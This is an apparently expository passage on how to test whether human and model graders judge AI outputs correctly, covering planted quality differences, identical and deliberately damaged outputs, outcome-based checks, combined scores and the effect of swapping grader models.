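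*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) shows that easy contrasts can hide this weakness. It tested programs that score an answer by its similarity to a reference. Most ordered broad classes of answers better than chance but did much worse on neighbouring classes. One of them, COMET, scored a fully equivalent answer above a partial one only 47% of the time.

A good ranking also doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. Given enough questions, the grader in the example above ranks A and B correctly. But when only one answer is correct, it picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, and in more than half of all pairs it names a winner between two equally correct answers. This error rate may be acceptable for choosing a supplier, but not for choosing which of two answers to send to a client.

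Graders can also pass a known-answer test without judging correctness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained a program to predict the right verdicts in five public test sets from surface form alone. It matched 55% to 67% of them, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers. Another set, RewardBench, had a control meant to stop graders from scoring well by choosing longer answers, but it left the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs. An evaluator should therefore check how well a rule such as "choose the longer output" does on a test set before relying on a grader's score on it.

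### Planted quality differences

Tasks such as drafting a contract clause have no reference answer. For these, the evaluator can deliberately produce outputs of different quality and check whether graders rank them in the intended order.

*JUDGMENTBENCH* did this with 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write outputs that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judged the outputs. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs, alternating between the two methods from task to task.

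| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the planted order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that match the planted order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rubric's figure in the middle row, the researchers compared the scores a lawyer gave to two outputs and counted equal scores as half a match.

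The gap between the two correlations looks enormous partly because of how the researchers calculated them. With three levels and no ties, a task's rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect order lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The average would be about 0.908 if 24 or 25 tasks were ordered perfectly and each remaining task had one such swap.

The researchers also pooled the lawyers' judgements before calculating these correlations. Each comparison of two levels on a task received 11 to 23 verdicts. If 17 lawyers each have a 67% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled verdicts put two levels in the planted order 91% of the time on average, so pooling explains most of the difference between the 66.9% accuracy of single verdicts and the 0.908 correlation. Even after pooling,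 the rubric scores ordered the levels correctly only 53% to 60% of the time. An evaluator with only one lawyer per pair should expect a gap closer to the 13 points found in single comparisons (95% interval 7 to 19 points).

Length is a more serious problem. The output from the higher level was nearly always longer, so lawyers could have recovered the planted order by choosing the longer document. To test this, the researchers had Claude write longer versions of the weaker outputs, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

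If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent outputs' original advantage, and they would win about 57% of the time at equal length. This makes it much less certain that the lawyers recognised depth or precision itself. It doesn't prove that they were biased, because a longer analysis may cover more, and the rewritten outputs may have improved in other ways. The follow-up didn't repeat the rubric scoring, so we don't know whether length would have affected rubric scores less.

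Another objection is that the prompts may have changed qualities that the rubrics don't score. The researchers examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six planted qualities, but most of those matched completeness. When lawyers scored outputs from two levels on the same item, they gave both the same points about three quarters of the time. Presumably Claude included most of the required content even when the prompt asked for intermediate work. If so, outputs from the two levels should score about equally on a rubric that lists required content.

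GPT-5.4's scores suggest that the planted order may have been partly wrong. It gave excellent outputs slightly more rubric points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but deducted more for faults such as invented or irrelevant material (3.0 against 1.9). Without these penalties, the average score for excellent outputs was higher than for intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. If the faults were real, the "excellent" outputs were worse in a way a client might care about. But penalties made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric scores, so they can't explain why those scores didn't match the planted order.

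Using pairwise comparisons to confirm the planted differences may also have favoured pairwise choice, because differences that pairwise judging can detect are likely to pass such a check. After a lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method, GPT-5.4 compared outputs in pairs, preferring excellent to good 69 times out of 100 and good to intermediate 67 times.

The most senior lawyers, those with at least 20 years' experience, chose the planted better output only 55.7% of the time, while those with four to seven years' experience chose it 74.3% of the time. Either long experience makes people worse at this task, which seems unlikely, or the prompts added a quality that senior lawyers value less.

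Real work is also often strong in one respect and weak in another, and a rubric might handle such work better than comparison does. The researchers tested this with outputs that mixed levels across the six qualities. GPT-5.4 still recovered the order more often by comparing outputs (58%) than by using a rubric (45%). This answers the objection, at least for that grader, but these outputs also came from prompts asking for more or less of the same six qualities.

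### What rubrics are still good for

*JUDGMENTBENCH* suggests keeping rubrics as a tool for analysis, or giving them to lawyers as a guide while they compare outputs. A rubric can show that a system regularly overlooks, say, the deadlines in an agreement. A developer needs that information to improve the system, and a client may need it to decide whether to trust the system.

One reasonable approach is to rank systems by pairwise choice and apply the rubric only to a sample of the losing outputs. A lawyer can make about two and a half comparisons in the time it takes to score one output, so sampling saves a good deal of money.

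Criteria seem to work better when graders apply them to both outputs at once. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a model grader tried to predict which of two pieces of code people preferred. Scoring each piece separately on a list of criteria gave the right prediction 47.5% to 50.3% of the time, depending on how the scores were combined. Comparing the two pieces on each criterion raised this to 61.8%, slightly above the 60.4% for a single overall comparison. But the target was a pairwise preference, which gives comparison an advantage. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a less favourable result from US exams, where a model grader that compared answers in pairs using the rubric performed only as well as ordinary rubric marking.

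Rubrics and ratings can also provide information about absolute quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by rating them and by comparing them. They agreed more when comparing, but the resulting scores for one category of painting were not on the same scale as those for another. A law firm has the same problem if it wants to know whether a system is better at contracts than at court filings, because comparing contracts only with other contracts can't show this.

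### Identical and damaged outputs

An evaluator can test graders by giving them two copies of the same output, much as medical trials give some patients a placebo to find out how much they improve without the drug. The graders should always call a tie if ties are allowed, and otherwise should pick each side about equally often.

A grader can pass this test by calling everything a tie, so Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, paired it with a test of real differences. For each of 102 tasks, model graders judged two identical answers, and also a better and a worse answer of similar length. They did this under ordinary instructions and under strict ones that made ties easier to call:

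| Grader | Instructions | Named a winner between identical answers | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Ordinary | 0 of 102 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% |

The identical answers can't distinguish these four cases, although one of them misses about 40% of the real differences. Even zero mistakes in 102 trials is compatible with a true mistake rate of up to 2.9%.

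Identical copies are also an easy test, because a grader can notice that the texts match without judging their quality. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts. But when Usami and colleagues gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, it chose the same side before and after the answers were swapped for 58 of the pairs. A harder version of the test therefore uses outputs that differ in wording but not in quality. Such pairs are difficult to make in ordinary prose, but for code the researchers could make them rigorously by running two differently written programs on every allowed input and confirming that their results always matched.

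The evaluator can also test the whole procedure by running one system twice and entering the two sets of outputs as if they came from different systems. With 400 independent verdicts and no real difference between the sets, each should win about 45% to 55% of comparisons in 19 out of 20 such tests. A result well outside that range suggests that something distinguishes the sets, such as a filename or one set always appearing on the same side of the screen. The test can't detect a bias towards long or confident outputs, because both sets have the same style.

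Deliberately damaged outputs show which faults graders miss. For the cost memo, the evaluator could delete a row from a correct spreadsheet and change the memo's total to match. The two documents would still agree, and the memo would read as smoothly as before. If graders prefer the correct version in only 22 of 40 such pairs, they are probably not checking the rows against the firm's records. Other pairs should contain a harmless change, such as reordered rows. Graders who also reject the reordered spreadsheets are reacting to any change rather than to errors.

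Chen and colleagues used harmless and harmful edits to test seven model graders, which judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the graders were set to be about equally stable, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. A test that measured only stability would have rated these graders highly.

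The graders were about 12 percentage points more likely to react when a claim became broader ("in this basin" became "in all basins") than when it became more certain ("may improve" became "substantially improves"). Their weaker response to added certainty fits the evidence that confident wording sways graders, and a single overall figure would not have shown it. Because the graders rated single claims, the effect could be a different size in pairwise judging.

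### What happens to the work afterwards

The most convincing test is whether verdicts predict an outcome people care about for its own sake. For code, this might be whether maintainers merge a change, as in METR's studies. For the cost memo, it might be how long the firm's accountants spend correcting it.

Outcomes such as winning a court case usually depend on more than the quality of the work. *JUDGMENTBENCH* considered asking lawyers which of two court briefs came from the winning side, but rejected the idea because a strong brief can lose when the facts or the law favour the opponent. A grader who predicted the winner well might know the judge's habits rather than recognise good writing.

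Programmers may also accept a completion out of convenience. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses records from an editor that shows programmers two ways to complete their code. It keeps only the cases in which the programmer accepted the completion shown second, because people may accept the first without reading the other. This removes many careless choices, but it also makes the second completion the correct answer in every case. The evaluator therefore has to shuffle the two completions before giving them to a model grader, or a grader that always picks the second will get a perfect score.

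A grader can also appear accurate because most of the test cases have the same answer. Some companies sell model graders that predict which of two web page designs will attract more customers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that public collections of such tests mostly contain successful changes, so a grader that always prefers the changed page scores about 75% to 85%, even though it would never tell a company which change to drop. An evaluator can expose this by reporting accuracy separately for successful and failed changes, since this grader would score 100% on the successes and 0% on the failures. The developers of the grader in that study found one promising way to use it, but their test on new data was inconclusive.

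Comparing groups can help when individual outcomes are noisy. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests whether AI systems that review research papers make more comments on papers that are weaker according to outside indicators. With GPT-5.5, the weaker of two randomly chosen papers received more comments 83% of the time, counting ties as half. This is good evidence that the number of comments is related to something those indicators measure, but the groups may also differ in topic or length. It doesn't show that any particular comment is right.

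Outcomes may also exist only for work that somebody used. If a firm sends clients only the memos that graders preferred, nobody learns how clients would have responded to the others. The evaluator can avoid this by also sending a random sample of the rejected memos, as long as someone first corrects any errors that could do harm and records how long the corrections took.

### Validating a combined score

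A mixed evaluation needs a test of the combination as well as of its parts. Suppose a firm has 100 pairs of memos and knows, for each pair, which memo its accountants spent less time correcting. Neither the check nor the graders had access to those times. The arithmetic check passes only one memo in 30 of the pairs. A combined rule follows the check in those 30 and the graders in the other 70:

| Rule | Right in the 30 pairs the check separates | Right in the other 70 | Total |
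|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone, with a coin toss when results are equal | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| Graders alone | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Combined | 27 | 50 | 77 |

The combination is worth using only if it beats both of its parts, as it does here. Because the combined rule and the graders give identical verdicts on 70 pairs, the evaluator can compare them using only the pairs where they differ. If they differ on 13 and the combined rule is right on 12 of those, its advantage is unlikely to be luck. If the firm tries 20 rules on these outcomes and keeps the best, it needs a new set of outcomes to find out how good that rule is.

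Removing one part of a rubric at a time can show which parts matter. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes a rubric for judging sets of search results and compares its verdicts with 2,000 human verdicts not used to build it. Agreement was 79.3% with the full rubric and 68.7% without any rubric. Removing the criteria for faults lowered agreement to 72.8%. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered it only to 79.0%, six pairs fewer than with the full rubric. The researchers conclude that every component is effective, but a difference of six pairs could easily be chance unless the two versions gave different verdicts on fewer than about ten pairs. Users of this rubric could probably skip choosing weights.

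When the weights do express a value judgement, the evaluator should report how the result changes with them. In the earlier example of 100 cost memos, system A got more totals right and graders preferred system B. On the weighted score, B's lead is:

| Weight on the check | B's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 |

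If everyone at the firm would accept a weight between 30% and 60%, they don't need to agree on an exact figure to put B ahead. But every interval in the table includes zero, so adding more tasks is more urgent than choosing a weight.

Changing the graders can alter the result even more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model graders judge the same 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems on Arena. They compared the resulting rankings with the one from human votes on those pairs:

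| Model grader | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Pairs of systems in a different order from the voters' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 42% |

Evaluators without human verdicts often repeat an evaluation with a grader from another company and take agreement as confirmation. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of systems where human voters had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite in 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Luna reached a clear result on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors, leaving seven right out of eight, but gave no result for the other 15 pairs. Without the human votes, an evaluator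 couldn't tell whether requiring agreement had removed any errors.

A grader that does well on one set of tasks may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 model graders on three benchmarks, and some graders' ranks changed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Evaluators therefore need to test a grader on the kind of work it will judge.

Han and Kim's results also show the limits of validating one set of preferences against another. The two small, cheap graders agreed with the voters more than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 did. This may mean that Opus is a poor judge or that it noticed errors the voters missed, and we can't tell which from the votes. The same doubt applies to combined scores fitted to Arena ratings, as in the SWE-IF study.

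When no outcome is available, the next best standard is a much more careful judgement than the one being tested. For a few dozen pairs of cost memos, the firm could pay two accountants to recalculate each total from the original invoices before choosing the better memo. The accountants would then know whether each total is right, though how much a clumsy paragraph matters would still be a matter of opinion.
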